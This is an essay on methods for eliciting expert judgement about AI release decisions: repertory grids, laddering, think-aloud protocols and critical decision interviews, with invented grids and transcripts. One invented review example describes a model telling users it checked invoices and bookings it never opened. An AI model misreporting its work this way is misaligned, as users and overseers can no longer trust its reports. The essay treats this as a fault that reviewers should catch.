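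Baum's study is better evidence that triads bring out distinctions that matter. Earlier experiments had shown that 13 features, such as the number of crossing lines, affect how easily people read these diagrams. Baum split the students into three groups of ten, each with its own set of diagrams, and every group came up with all 13 features unprompted. The students also drew two distinctions that Baum could not find in the literature, both about the empty areas enclosed by the lines. However, someone had to judge which of the students' phrases matched the researchers' terms, and a generous judge would find more matches. The students also had the diagrams in front of them, whereas an expert comparing releases relies mostly on memory.

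Six elements make 20 possible triads and twelve make 220, so the interviewer needs a rule for stopping. Baum stopped after three triads in a row produced nothing new, and hid earlier answers so the students would not look for synonyms.

### Laddering

Many constructs are too vague to use at first. Laddering means asking further questions to move from one construct to a related one. If one of Baum's students called a diagram beautiful, the interviewer would keep asking what made it so until the student named something visible, such as symmetry. When a tester found the bot patronising, Van der Maden and colleagues' chatbot team lacked this step from a vague judgement to an observable sign.

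An interviewer can also ladder up, from a sign to the reason it matters. In an invented interview, an expert distinguishes releases that testers felt at ease about from releases that made them uneasy. The interviewer asks how the expert could tell, and the expert recalls that uneasy testers kept rephrasing the same question to the model. The interviewer then asks why that matters, and the expert says testers notice things that users will only report weeks later.

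The step down deserves more trust than the step up, because someone can check it against chat logs to see whether the testers really did repeat their questions. The step up is a request for reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson found that people answer such requests fluently whether or not the reasons they give are the real ones. An interviewer should record the answer as the expert's theory of why testers' unease matters, which may or may not match the expert's verdicts.

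### Rating the cases and returning the grid

The expert now rates every element on every construct, commonly from 1 at one end to 5 at the other. A rating of 3 is ambiguous because it can mean that a release lies halfway between the ends, that both ends fit, or that neither does. Some researchers let people record "both" and "neither" separately.

The ratings can be more precise than the judgements behind them. An expert who remembers a vague discomfort about a launch must still rate it a 3 or a 4, and any later calculation will use that number as if it were exact. Letting the expert leave a cell empty helps a little. Repeating the ratings some days later gives an idea of how stable they are.

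The interviewer then returns the grid to the expert, as the program KITTEN did during the interview. In Shaw and Gaines' demonstration, a user called Bill compares managers he has known. The program finds that he has rated two of them almost identically and prompts him for a construct that separates them. Bill proposes the amount of supervision each needs, but still rates the two similarly. When two constructs receive nearly the same ratings, the program displays the pair, and Bill adds another manager whose ratings on them might differ. If he had rated the new manager alike on both, the two constructs might have been one distinction with two names.

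### Six invented releases

Suppose an expert at an AI developer has rated six past releases, A to F, on three constructs and given each release a verdict. The whole grid is invented.

| A rating of 1 means | A | B | C | D | E | F | A rating of 5 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems show early | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Problems show late |
| Can be withdrawn | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Cannot be withdrawn |
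| Testers at ease | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Testers uneasy |
| Would release again | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Would not release again |

A matching score measures how alike two rows are:

matching score = 1 − (sum of the differences between the two rows) ÷ (largest possible sum)

The ratings for testers' unease differ from the verdicts by 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which sum to 2. Two ratings can differ by at most 4 and there are six releases, so the largest possible sum is 24. The score is 1 − 2/24, or 92 per cent.

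| Rows compared | Sum of differences | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' unease and verdict | 2 | 92% |
| Late problems and verdict | 4 | 83% |
| Withdrawal and verdict | 4 | 83% |
| Late problems and withdrawal | 2 | 92% |
| Late problems and testers' unease | 6 | 75% |
| Withdrawal and testers' unease | 6 | 75% |

Suppose the expert had said before the interview that their main concern was whether the company could withdraw a model. Their verdicts match the testers' unease more closely than they match the company's ability to withdraw, but that does not prove the expert wrong. Most of the gap comes from release B, which the expert would not release again even though its problems showed early and the company could withdraw it at once. B resembles the GPT-4o update in this respect, which OpenAI rolled back within days. The interviewer can now ask what was wrong with B, given that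 the company could withdraw it. That is a much better question than "what is your main concern?"

The expert might reply that a few days were enough to do harm, and so add a construct that was missing from the grid. Or the expert might realise that the testers' reaction had counted for more than they thought. It is also possible that knowing B went badly makes the expert remember the testers as uneasy. Only notes that the testers made before the launch could rule that out.

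The interviewer should also ask about the 92 per cent match between late problems and withdrawal. The expert may have a single concern behind both, such as how long the company would have to live with a mistake. Or the match may be an accident of these six releases, none of which combines late problems with easy withdrawal. The interviewer could ask for one that does, perhaps a hosted model with a fault that nobody found for months, and see whether the expert rates it differently on the two constructs.

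### How little six cases can prove

Two rows of ratings chosen at random from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely, would match at 60 per cent on average, so a score of 75 per cent is unimpressive. Changing one rating by one point moves a score by about four percentage points. The gap between 92 and 83 is therefore two such changes, which an expert could easily make on another day. If the interviewer leaves out release B, the order reverses, with withdrawal matching the verdict at 95 per cent and the other two constructs at 90.

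Taken alone, the 92 per cent match is probably not pure chance. If someone shuffled the six ratings for testers' unease at random, only one order in 90 would match the verdicts as closely. But an expert may produce twenty constructs. Even if none of them had anything to do with the verdict, and each had a one-in-90 chance of matching it this closely, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one matched that closely. A close match also doesn't show what caused the verdict.

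Twenty constructs make 190 pairs to compare, so researchers use a computer to look for patterns. Cluster analysis joins the two most similar rows, then the next most similar, and so on until every row belongs to a group. In the invented grid, testers' unease joins the verdict, late problems join withdrawal, and these two pairs join last. The same procedure works on the columns. Releases C and F differ by a single point across the grid, so the expert sees them as nearly the same case on these constructs. FOCUS, the clustering program in KITTEN, puts similar rows next to each other and keeps the original ratings visible, so the expert can see where a cluster came from and dispute it.

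Principal component analysis looks for a few combined scales that capture most of the differences between the elements. Each release gets a score on the combined scale:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Here x₁ to x₄ are the release's four ratings, each minus its row's average, and w₁ to w₄ are weights. The computer finds the weights that spread the releases out the most. The squared weights must sum to 1, since otherwise the computer could increase the spread just by making the weights larger. It then finds another scale, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

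For the invented grid, the leading scale accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation. All four rows contribute to it in the same direction, so it runs roughly from releases that went well to releases that went badly. The next scale accounts for another 13 per cent and mainly separates release B from the others. The expert could have seen both patterns by reading the table. Component analysis is more useful for large grids, but it cannot compensate for too few cases. With only six releases, a weighted sum of five unrelated constructs plus a constant can reproduce any set of verdicts exactly, including made-up ones.

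### Grids in the expert systems of the 1980s

Engineers took up the grid to help them build expert systems, programs that store a specialist's know-how and apply it to new cases. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing infections, used if-then rules. For example, if the patient had a certain type of infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then one rule assigned a strength of 0.7 to the conclusion that a particular organism was responsible. Programmers had to get such rules from specialists, which was so difficult that Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called it the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

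*Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* (Boose, 1984) described a program that interviewed the expert without any engineers present and had a first working prototype ready in two hours. Another program, KITTEN, also turned grids into rules. In one example, a grid rated ten employees on fourteen constructs. KITTEN treated each end of a construct as a statement that was true of each employee to some degree, and searched for statements that implied others. One rule it found was that people the appraiser considered intelligent, creative, reliable and professional received a high overall rating. But this may be circular, because an appraiser who already thinks well of somebody is likely to call that person creative. KITTEN could also propose rules based on very little evidence. In the demonstration, it proposed that dim managers are unwilling when the user, Bill, had supplied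 only three constructs. Bill noticed how little data supported the rule and ignored it.

Engineers at Boeing and Lockheed reported success with grids, but expert systems as a whole achieved less than their builders had promised. Shaw and Gaines, in *Expertise and expert systems*, attribute this largely to the rules, which stay fixed while the experts they came from keep learning from new cases. Shaw and Gaines had spent decades developing grid software, so they had reason to blame the rules rather than the grids. Still, their explanation fits their example of a lasting success, an expert system in a fermentation plant at the drug company Eli Lilly, which freed 40 hours a month of the expert's time. Fermentation is fairly stable, whereas AI models gain new abilities every few months, so a rule drawn from six past releases could be out of date by the seventh. A developer would do better to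 use the grid to find questions for its experts than to base decisions on the rules alone.

Companies that want AI agents to work like their own specialists now face the same bottleneck. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert* (2026) draws on interviews with two Siemens experts, one in simulation software and one in data visualisation, which combined direct questions with discussion of example tasks. Both experts could state clear rules outright. Their knowledge had not been recorded, but it was not tacit in any strong sense, so a grid would have been unnecessary.

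### A controlled comparison

Nicholson's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1992), compared the grid with a simpler method. Of 32 volunteers, 22 used both methods, at least a week apart, to describe how they recognised eight everyday objects. In the simpler method, volunteers listed the objects, then the features that mattered and the forms each could take, such as a disc or a loop for shape, and then gave at least one example of each object. Software derived rules from both methods' results using the same procedure. It then combined features at random to make new descriptions, and each volunteer named the object that fitted. Nicholson counted how often the rules gave the same name.

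| | Grid | Features and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rules agreed with the volunteer | 72% | 77% |
| Total time | 36 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time spent naming distinctions | 11.7 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The difference in agreement was not statistically significant, but the differences in time were. Nicholson had expected the grid to be faster at the stage of naming distinctions, but it was slower. The grid also tended to produce constructs such as "metallic" against "non-metallic", in which one end is the negation of the other.

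Nicholson concluded that the methods were equally accurate, but with only 22 people, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. A more serious weakness for release decisions is that the test built its descriptions only from features the volunteer had already mentioned, so missing an important feature did not lower a method's score. Most people can also describe a paper clip, so the study did not test the grid on distinctions that are hard to put into words, which is where its supporters recommend it. The thesis does support asking directly when experts can already describe what they look for, since the grid took longer and was no more accurate in the test.

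### Twelve experts on human control of military AI

A 2025 grid study, *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, dealt with a question much closer to AI release. Governments and military organisations want to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" but have not agreed on what that requires. Researchers in the Netherlands and Australia interviewed twelve experts, each with more than ten years' experience: four in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three philosophers and one from the military. A developer's release meeting similarly brings together several professions to apply a standard that nobody has fully defined.

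The elements were eight real and imaginary systems, including an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a small drone that hunts a person by face, a robot that follows typed instructions, and an agent that spreads false stories on social media. Each expert practised for ten minutes on a cat, a dog, a fish and an elephant. They then spent about an hour comparing the systems in threes "from a perspective of control" and rating them from 1 to 5. The researchers added one row to every grid, from "morally permissible" to "morally wrong". About twenty minutes of open questions followed.

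The experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers grouped them by hand, with one proposing groups and another revising them until they agreed. They placed 111 constructs in 17 shared groups and set 19 aside as unclear. The other 26 were each mentioned by only one expert. No shared construct came up in all twelve interviews. For each pair of experts, the researchers divided the number of constructs both had used by the number either had used. The average was 0.18, where 1 would mean that every expert had used the same set. They knew of no other grid study that had calculated this figure, so it is unclear whether 0.18 is low for experts from such different fields.

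The researchers also measured how closely people who shared a construct agreed when applying it. For each system, they calculated the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures their spread, and then averaged it over the eight systems.

| Shared construct | Times mentioned | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal / lethal effect | 4 | 0.5 |
| Always abortable / very limited time to abort | 2 | 0.6 |
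| Continuous control / set and forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Low / high autonomy | 16 | 1.3 |
| Hard / easy to develop trust | 7 | 1.4 |
| Part of the team / not part of the team | 3 | 2.1 |

Ratings picked at random from 1 to 5 would have a spread of about 1.4, so the experts who mentioned trust agreed no better than chance about which systems a person could come to trust. Experts agreed hardly any better on autonomy, which came up most often and which some raised more than once. The spread of 2.1 for team membership is close to the largest that three ratings can have, so the experts took almost opposite views on nearly every system. They may have meant opposite things by the words, or one set of ratings may have been reversed, although the researchers looked for reversed scales and corrected them.

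Agreement was better on things someone could check, such as whether an operator can still call off an attack. If the same holds for AI releases, experts will agree more about whether the company can withdraw a model than about how uneasy the testers were. They would need to ladder the unease down to signs they can all see before anyone averages their ratings.

On average, the experts judged the agent that spreads false stories the most morally wrong, followed by the small drone that hunts people. The ratings varied widely, and the experts explained why in their answers to the open questions. Some thought the drone immoral because its face recognition was unreliable, while others saw no basic difference between it and a weapon that homes in on radar. Some thought a robot that works like a teammate more acceptable because people stay involved, while others worried that it would accept instructions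 broad enough to hide an immoral order. Many also wanted to know how the developers had tested the algorithm and exactly where the military would use it, so some of the disagreement came from experts filling gaps in the descriptions with their own assumptions. Interviewers at an AI developer could reduce this disagreement by giving every expert the same test results for each release.

The researchers did not calculate which constructs were associated with moral disapproval, because eight elements are too few. The small number is also a reason to be cautious about the principal component analysis of all 156 constructs, in which two components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. Ratings of eight elements can produce at most seven components, however many constructs the experts supply.

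### The distinction only one expert draws

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method related to the grid. The researchers interview senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, about actual AI outputs. They ask which cues the experts noticed, what they were comparing the output with, and what would have changed their minds. They then compare the experts' reasoning to find recurring standards for automated systems to apply. Like the grid, the interviews use concrete cases, but the experts don't all rate a fixed set of elements, so the researchers can't calculate matching scores.

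Keeping only recurring standards protects the result from one person's opinions, but it would have discarded the 26 constructs in the military study that only one expert used. Such constructs may be the most valuable for a release decision. A distinction that only one tester draws may be a quirk, or it may concern a fault that nobody else has spotted. The interviewer can find out more by explaining it to the other experts and asking them to rate the same releases on it. If they can't apply it, or their ratings vary as widely as the ratings for trust did, the construct needs more laddering before anyone relies on it. If their ratings are close to the first expert's, they could already see the difference but had not thought to mention it.

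## Thinking aloud while judging

A repertory grid depends on what an expert remembers about past releases, whereas thinking aloud records a judgement as the expert makes it. The expert does a real task, such as reviewing the papers for a release, and says whatever comes to mind while being recorded. An analyst then works through the transcript to see what the expert noticed, in what order, and what they did about it.

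The psychologists Ericsson and Simon set out the theory behind the method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), which they later expanded into a book. They were partly answering Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants gave false reasons for their choices. Ericsson and Simon argued that the participants had to guess because the questions asked about things they had never attended to. On this view, people should report more accurately when they only have to say what is already on their minds.

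### Three levels of report

In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report only what passes through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at a time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might reach 315 before 765 and could say both numbers, but someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer in one step and has no intermediate result to report.

The model sorts reports by how much extra work they require. At Level 1, a person voices a thought already in words, such as the 315. At Level 2, the person finds words for an image or an impression, which may slow them down but should not change what they think next. At Level 3, the request makes the person do something more with their thoughts, such as pick out thoughts of one type or give a reason. Ericsson and Simon's example is a driver who has to name every hazard on the road, and so must keep checking whether each thing they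 see counts as one.

Asking a reviewer to "mention any safety concerns" is the same sort of request. Asking "why did you think that?" is too, because the reviewer may have had no reason in mind, and looking for one brings in new thoughts. Thinking aloud in the strict sense includes only Levels 1 and 2.

### Running a session

The instruction is to say everything that passes through your mind. The script for *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of programmers, added that thoughts that seemed irrelevant were also of interest, and told the programmers to announce every move from one file to another. Ericsson and Simon would object to the announcements, since people don't normally keep track of where they are looking, and a screen recording gives the same information.

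Reviewers do a practice task before the real one. Mental multiplication works well because the interviewer knows what the steps should sound like. A reviewer who says "forty-five sevens, three hundred and fifteen" is thinking aloud, but one who says "I always start with the units because that's how I learned it" is explaining and should try again.

People fall silent when the work gets hard, which is often when the interviewer most wants to hear them. The experimenter in the programming study waited 20 seconds and then asked "What are you thinking?" Saying "keep talking" is safer because it doesn't call for an answer. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (2025), a researcher sat with two clinicians who were judging explanations of an AI system's predictions, and spoke only after about ten seconds of silence. The clinicians talked in Italian, their own language. An AI developer with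 staff from many countries should also offer them the choice of thinking aloud in their own language.

Many people say little when no interviewer is present. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 640 people thought aloud online while trying to make 24 from four given numbers. Participants did two practice problems, and software told them to speak up if they had been too quiet over the previous 20 seconds. The researchers still discarded about a fifth of the recordings for containing nothing relevant.

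### Reporting during the task or just after it

Ericsson and Simon call a report given during the task concurrent and one given afterwards retrospective. Concurrent reports are usually more trustworthy. Storing a new item in long-term memory takes about eight to ten seconds, so by the end of a page a reviewer may have forgotten a passing doubt about one sentence. People looking back may also insert, drop or alter thoughts, according to *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* (2026).

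A report given straight after a short task is close to one given during it, because some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory. A reviewer could therefore report after each sample conversation instead of after all fifty, when similar conversations would have blurred together. To get memories rather than a theory of how they judge, the interviewer could say "Tell me everything you remember thinking as you read that" instead of "How do you judge these?" If the interviewer asks whether the tone was a problem, a "yes" is weak evidence that the reviewer thought about tone at the time. The evidence is much stronger if the reviewer brings up tone unasked.

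Sometimes only a retrospective report is possible. A tester can't think aloud while talking to a voice assistant.

### An invented review

Suppose a reviewer at an AI developer reads a draft recommendation to release a new model to all customers, then a page of test results, then three sample conversations in which the model carries out office tasks. The case, transcript and figures are invented. The reviewer writes, "I support general release. Test results are slightly better than the previous model's, and I saw no serious problems in the conversations."

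An analyst cuts the recording into single thoughts and gives each one a code from a short list. "Reads" means taking in information, "questions" means asking for evidence that isn't there, and "sets aside" means dropping an unanswered question. The analyst should settle the list and finish coding before seeing the verdict.

| | Looking at | Words spoken | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | "General release, okay" | Reads |
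| 2 | Test results | "Harmful requests, refuses ninety-eight per cent" | Reads |
| 3 | Test results | "last one was ninety-seven" | Compares |
| 4 | Test results | "good" | Accepts |
| 5 | Conversation 1 | "says it's checked the invoice" | Reads |
| 6 | Conversation 1 | "where did it open the invoice" | Questions |
| 7 | Conversation 1 | "can't see it opening anything" | Questions |
| 8 | Conversation 1 | "probably cut for length" | Sets aside |
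| 9 | Conversation 2 | "fine, bit wordy" | Accepts |
| 10 | Conversation 3 | "checked the booking, again, where" | Questions |
| 11 | Draft | "well, they've said release" | Sets aside |
| 12 | Draft | "yeah, fine" | Decides |

The reviewer questioned three times whether the model had done the checks it reported, and never got an answer. The verdict left this out, though not necessarily to hide it, since the reviewer may have thought the matter was settled by then. The reviewer was relying on a guess that somebody had shortened the logs, which a colleague with the full logs could check in minutes. If the logs are complete, the model reported checks to users that it never did, which is close to the fault OpenAI cited when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

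Segment 11 is harder to interpret. The reviewer may have deferred to whoever wrote the draft, or may only have been rereading it aloud, in which case the right code is "reads". This is why two analysts should code the transcript separately. Even if both choose "sets aside", one remark can't show that the draft swayed the reviewer. The developer could test that by giving other reviewers the same papers without the recommendation.

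The number of segments is also a poor guide to importance. The reviewer devoted three segments to test results and one to a whole conversation, but an experienced reviewer can dismiss a bad conversation in one word.

Real transcripts run to hundreds of segments. For *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* (2026), researchers coded 2,155 sentences from clinicians trying out a diagnostic tool. They listed what the clinicians talked about, such as signs, possible diagnoses and missing information, and then sorted the statements connecting them. Wurgaft and colleagues' human coders needed about ten minutes to code each recording of about two minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, coded all 4,947 usable recordings in under two hours for $74, though it matched the human coders less closely than they matched each other. It was also coding steps in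 arithmetic, which are much easier to recognise than the moment when somebody gives up on a doubt.

### Whether speaking changes the judgement

If talking changed what reviewers decided, the transcript would describe a judgement they would not otherwise have made. Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive* (2011), combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to performance, with an average effect, expressed as a correlation, of −0.03. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did significantly better than people who worked in silence. Every kind of reporting tended to make the task take longer.

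Ericsson was testing his own theory, but Wurgaft and colleagues found mostly similar results. Participants who thought aloud solved 49 per cent of the problems, against 53 per cent for a silent group, and took about 125 seconds on each instead of 118. The difference in time was statistically significant, and the difference in solutions narrowly missed significance. The same problems were hard for both groups. The silent group had only 60 people, so a small loss of accuracy from thinking aloud remains possible.

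Averages can also hide differences between groups. Fox and Charness (2009), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, by the equivalent of 11 IQ points. Younger adults gained nothing. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, reviewed this and related work and concluded that the reason was still unclear. In an experiment of their own, older adults rated their confidence while solving the same kind of puzzle. The ratings helped those who were already sure of their reasoning and hurt those who weren't. An interviewer who wants to know how confident a reviewer is should leave the question until the end.

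The studies measured performance on tasks with right answers, but a release recommendation has no known right answer to check it against. A developer could still look for an effect of thinking aloud by having each reviewer judge twenty sample conversations aloud and another twenty in silence, then comparing how many they flag. Given the finding about explanation, a developer that wants more careful reviews might ask reviewers to explain themselves as they go, but one that wants to know how they normally judge should not.

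Describing something can also make it harder to recognise, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were 25 per cent worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who had listed American states and their capitals. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in laboratories in ten countries. Their first protocol mistakenly put a 20-minute crossword between the description and the line-up, and in 31 laboratories people who had described the robber were only 4 per cent less likely to identify him. When 22 of the laboratories ran it again with the crossword before the description, so that the line-up came right after the description, the figure rose to 16 per cent.

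Ericsson (2002) replied that people in such experiments are told what to describe, whereas people thinking aloud say whatever comes to mind. The instructions support this, since participants had to describe all of the robber's facial features and keep writing for five minutes. But a company demands much the same when it asks a tester to write a page on what felt wrong about a model. If it also wants to know whether the tester can tell the new model's replies from the old one's, it should run that test before asking for the page. The experiments used faces, and the ability to tell pieces of prose apart may be less easily disrupted by describing them.

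### Use in risky work and with AI systems

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), 25 intensive-care fellows thought aloud as they worked through four patient cases by video call, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. Fellows are doctors who have finished their general training and are starting to make decisions on their own. The patients stayed the same while the information from an AI system varied. That design would suit the invented review, where the open question was how the draft recommendation affected the reviewer.

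Clewley, Dodd and colleagues, in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design* (2019), planned a study in which bomb-disposal operators would compare past incidents in a repertory grid and go over one difficult incident in an interview before thinking aloud through simulated scenarios. From a literature review, they concluded that no single method captures all the steps of an expert's decision. The paper has no results from operators yet, but the order makes sense because the simulations can include situations that the operators have already described as difficult.

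Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, asked ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center to write questions about their own papers. The scientists thought aloud as they first read a model's answers, then reviewed the answers with a checklist of errors. Without the checklist, all ten spotted misreadings of their work, but only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers, and that was by luck, because the wrong name was the scientist's own. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, though its text lists only five.

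The model, Mixtral, was small and old by 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about the scientists than about current systems. The scientists may also have found some of the later problems just by reading the answers a second time. Still, if a reviewer never mentions invented citations in a transcript, they most likely didn't look for them. A developer that treats the reviewer's silence as approval will miss the faults that are hardest to see.

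Checklists can also narrow what people look for. In *WeAudit* (2025), users thought aloud while looking for harmful content in AI-generated images. Some relied too heavily on the researchers' examples, and one said a list of harms might limit people's responses. The NASA order, with free reading before the checklist, gets the benefit of both.

Some researchers combine thinking aloud with requests for explanation. The script for *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which five people judged an AI fact-checker, includes a warning that the researcher may ask participants why they did something. The answers may help improve the fact-checker, but they are Level 3 reports, and an analyst should code them separately from what participants said unasked.

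### Judgements that do not pass through words

Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that thinking aloud will fail when a judgement leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. Recognising something familiar, which may take 50 to 100 milliseconds, leaves none. Longer procedures also speed up with practice as their steps drop out of awareness. The users in *WeAudit* all had trouble saying which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, that something was off.

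A transcript will therefore contain the least detail about the judgements an expert has practised most. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026), a study of chess experts, gives the example of surgeons who can do a routine operation while chatting or listening to music, but must think hard when they find unexpected anatomy. A release reviewer would probably say most about unusual conversations and little about the ones they dismiss at a glance.

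Even then, the recording is of some use. If a tester says only "hm", the "hm" still marks the sentence that prompted it, and an interviewer can put the chatbot's reply beside two others and ask how it differs. Eye movements could mark such places without any words. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated how long people's eyes rested on each word while they chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. A long pause on a phrase may mean suspicion or just a difficult word.

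Thinking aloud also covers only the session itself. A tester who has used a model every day for three weeks may arrive with a settled opinion, and the transcript will contain that opinion but not the experiences that led to it. The developer could ask testers to record a short, dated voice note whenever something strikes them as odd.

Meetings are harder to capture because people speak to persuade or reassure each other, not to report their thoughts as they occur. Their standards can also change as they talk. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a team building a chatbot with outside experts. The experts edited draft criteria in a shared document, then compared their own assessments of the chatbot's replies with an automated judge's scores and found disagreements. The developers kept meeting to discuss which criteria mattered more.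 Recording one expert for one afternoon would have captured only one stage of this process. Experts also cannot think aloud through a release decision that the company has already made.

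## Structured interviews about past decisions

When a developer interviews its staff about how they judged a past launch, the answers depend partly on how much the interviewer decides beforehand. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses only the subject in advance. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a list of topics and some set questions, but can change their order and follow up on anything interesting. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same order, which makes the answers easy to compare, but the interviewer doesn't ask about anything else.

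Outside assessors of AI systems have begun to use set questions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues wrote questions for each group involved with a system, from the leaders and developers to the people it affects (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They tried the approach on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. The questions check whether people carried out their responsibilities. They could show that someone had reviewed a model's safeguards, but an interviewer would need other questions to find out why that person thought the safeguards were good enough.

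The critical decision method, designed for questions of that kind, is a semi-structured interview that goes over one real decision several times, using set questions called probes. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, adapted it from the critical incident technique, an older way of collecting accounts of notable events. It belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people have to notice, know and decide in their work. The review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* lists 36 studies that used the critical decision method and four that used thinking aloud.

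### What fire commanders notice

The method came out of interviews with fire commanders, who often have less than a minute to decide. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, report that the commanders rarely compared options side by side. They recognised a situation as typical of some kind, and so had a sense of what they could achieve, what to watch for and what to do. If they had time, they imagined carrying out the action, and considered another only if they saw a problem. One commander, who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass, thought of the usual harness and saw that it would not work. He rejected another standard piece of equipment, then imagined using a ladder belt, and used it.

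If this is how experts decide, asking why they preferred one option to another will produce an answer about a comparison they never made. Klein and MacGregor ask mainly about what the expert noticed and when their view of the situation changed. In one interview, a fire chief described a tanker full of jet fuel that had overturned and was burning on a motorway ramp. He was relieved to see that the tank had ruptured lengthwise, because an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half. Later a storm sewer behind him blew up. He realised that burning fuel had got into the sewers and that he could no longer manage the whole incident himself, so he called for more crews and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers.

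Release decisions usually take days and involve meetings, and the people making them do compare options, such as a delay and a restricted release. The theory of recognition may therefore fit the person who sets the launch date less well than it fits a tester who notices that a model seems slightly off. But a slow decision also leaves emails, test reports and logs, and an interviewer can check people's memories against them.

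### A launch delayed by two weeks

Suppose a developer is about to launch a model that handles refunds for online shops, and the manager in charge delays the launch by two weeks. When colleagues ask why, the manager says, "It wasn't ready." The case and the manager's answers are invented, but the probes come from Klein and MacGregor's guide for interviewing fire commanders.

When choosing a decision to ask about, Klein and MacGregor look for recent incidents, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. They also look for errors. The delay qualifies because every test score had met its target, so someone going by the scores alone would have launched. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to the parent method from the US health research agency AHRQ, recommends interviewing the person mainly responsible for the decision, in this case the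 manager.

The interviewer should read the test report and the release policy beforehand, so as not to use the expert's time on basic questions. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives the example of a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, where it would have made no sense to ask an expert "What is limestone?"

On the first pass, the manager tells the whole story without interruption. Klein and MacGregor found that this established the interviewer as a listener and made the commanders more cooperative. The interviewer then draws up a timeline and goes through it with the manager. Hoffman's wording for this step is "I'd like you to suggest corrections and additions." The interviewer then checks each entry against the records.

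| Day | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The model meets every target in a full test run | Test report |
| Wednesday | Engineers change the model's standing instructions to fix two faults | Change log |
| Thursday morning | The manager tries ten refund requests, each in two wordings | Chat history |
| Thursday afternoon | The manager asks how long it would take to restore the old model, and an engineer guesses an hour | Messages |
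| Friday | The manager delays the launch | Email |
| Next Tuesday | A shop in the trial reports a wrong refund | Support ticket |

The manager originally said that the shop's complaint came before the decision and helped settle it. The ticket shows that the complaint arrived four days after the decision. The manager was not lying, but the complaint cannot have been a reason for the delay.

The interviewer now returns to Friday and asks the probes.

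| Probe | Manager's answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| "What was the decision/command objective?" | "Launch something the shops wouldn't have to check." |
| "What information relevant to the decision was available and how was it obtained?" | "The test report, and I'd played with it on the Thursday." |
| "What other options were considered?" | "Three shops only. But I couldn't be sure we'd get them back onto the old one." |
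| "How was this option selected?" | "Two weeks was enough to run everything again." |
| "How might a less experienced officer have behaved differently?" | "They'd have looked at the scores. I looked at the date on them." |

Each answer leads to something the manager saw. The interviewer asks what happened while the manager was playing with the model, and learns that in three of the ten requests the refund changed when the manager reworded the request. The remark about the date means that the engineers had altered the model after its last full test. The worry about getting the shops back onto the old model came from the engineer's guess, because nobody had ever practised restoring it. "It wasn't ready" has become three cues:

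1. The model gave different refunds for the same request in different words.
2. The latest change to the model was more recent than the latest full test.
3. Nobody had rehearsed a return to the previous model.

A colleague without the manager's instincts could look for all three signs before the next launch. Laddering can also turn a vague judgement into observable signs, but here every sign comes from one occasion and can be checked against a record.

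On the last pass, the interviewer asks what would have changed the decision. Klein and MacGregor asked wildland fire commanders what might have happened if they had not acted, and the answers revealed the expectations behind their actions. Suppose the manager says that a new test run with good scores would have been enough to launch on time. The interviewer points out that the test run uses only one wording for each request, so it would have missed the changing refunds. The manager replies that the tests need several wordings. The developer now has a better test, but the manager's statement about launching on time is still only a prediction, and checking it would require the manager's verdicts on new cases.

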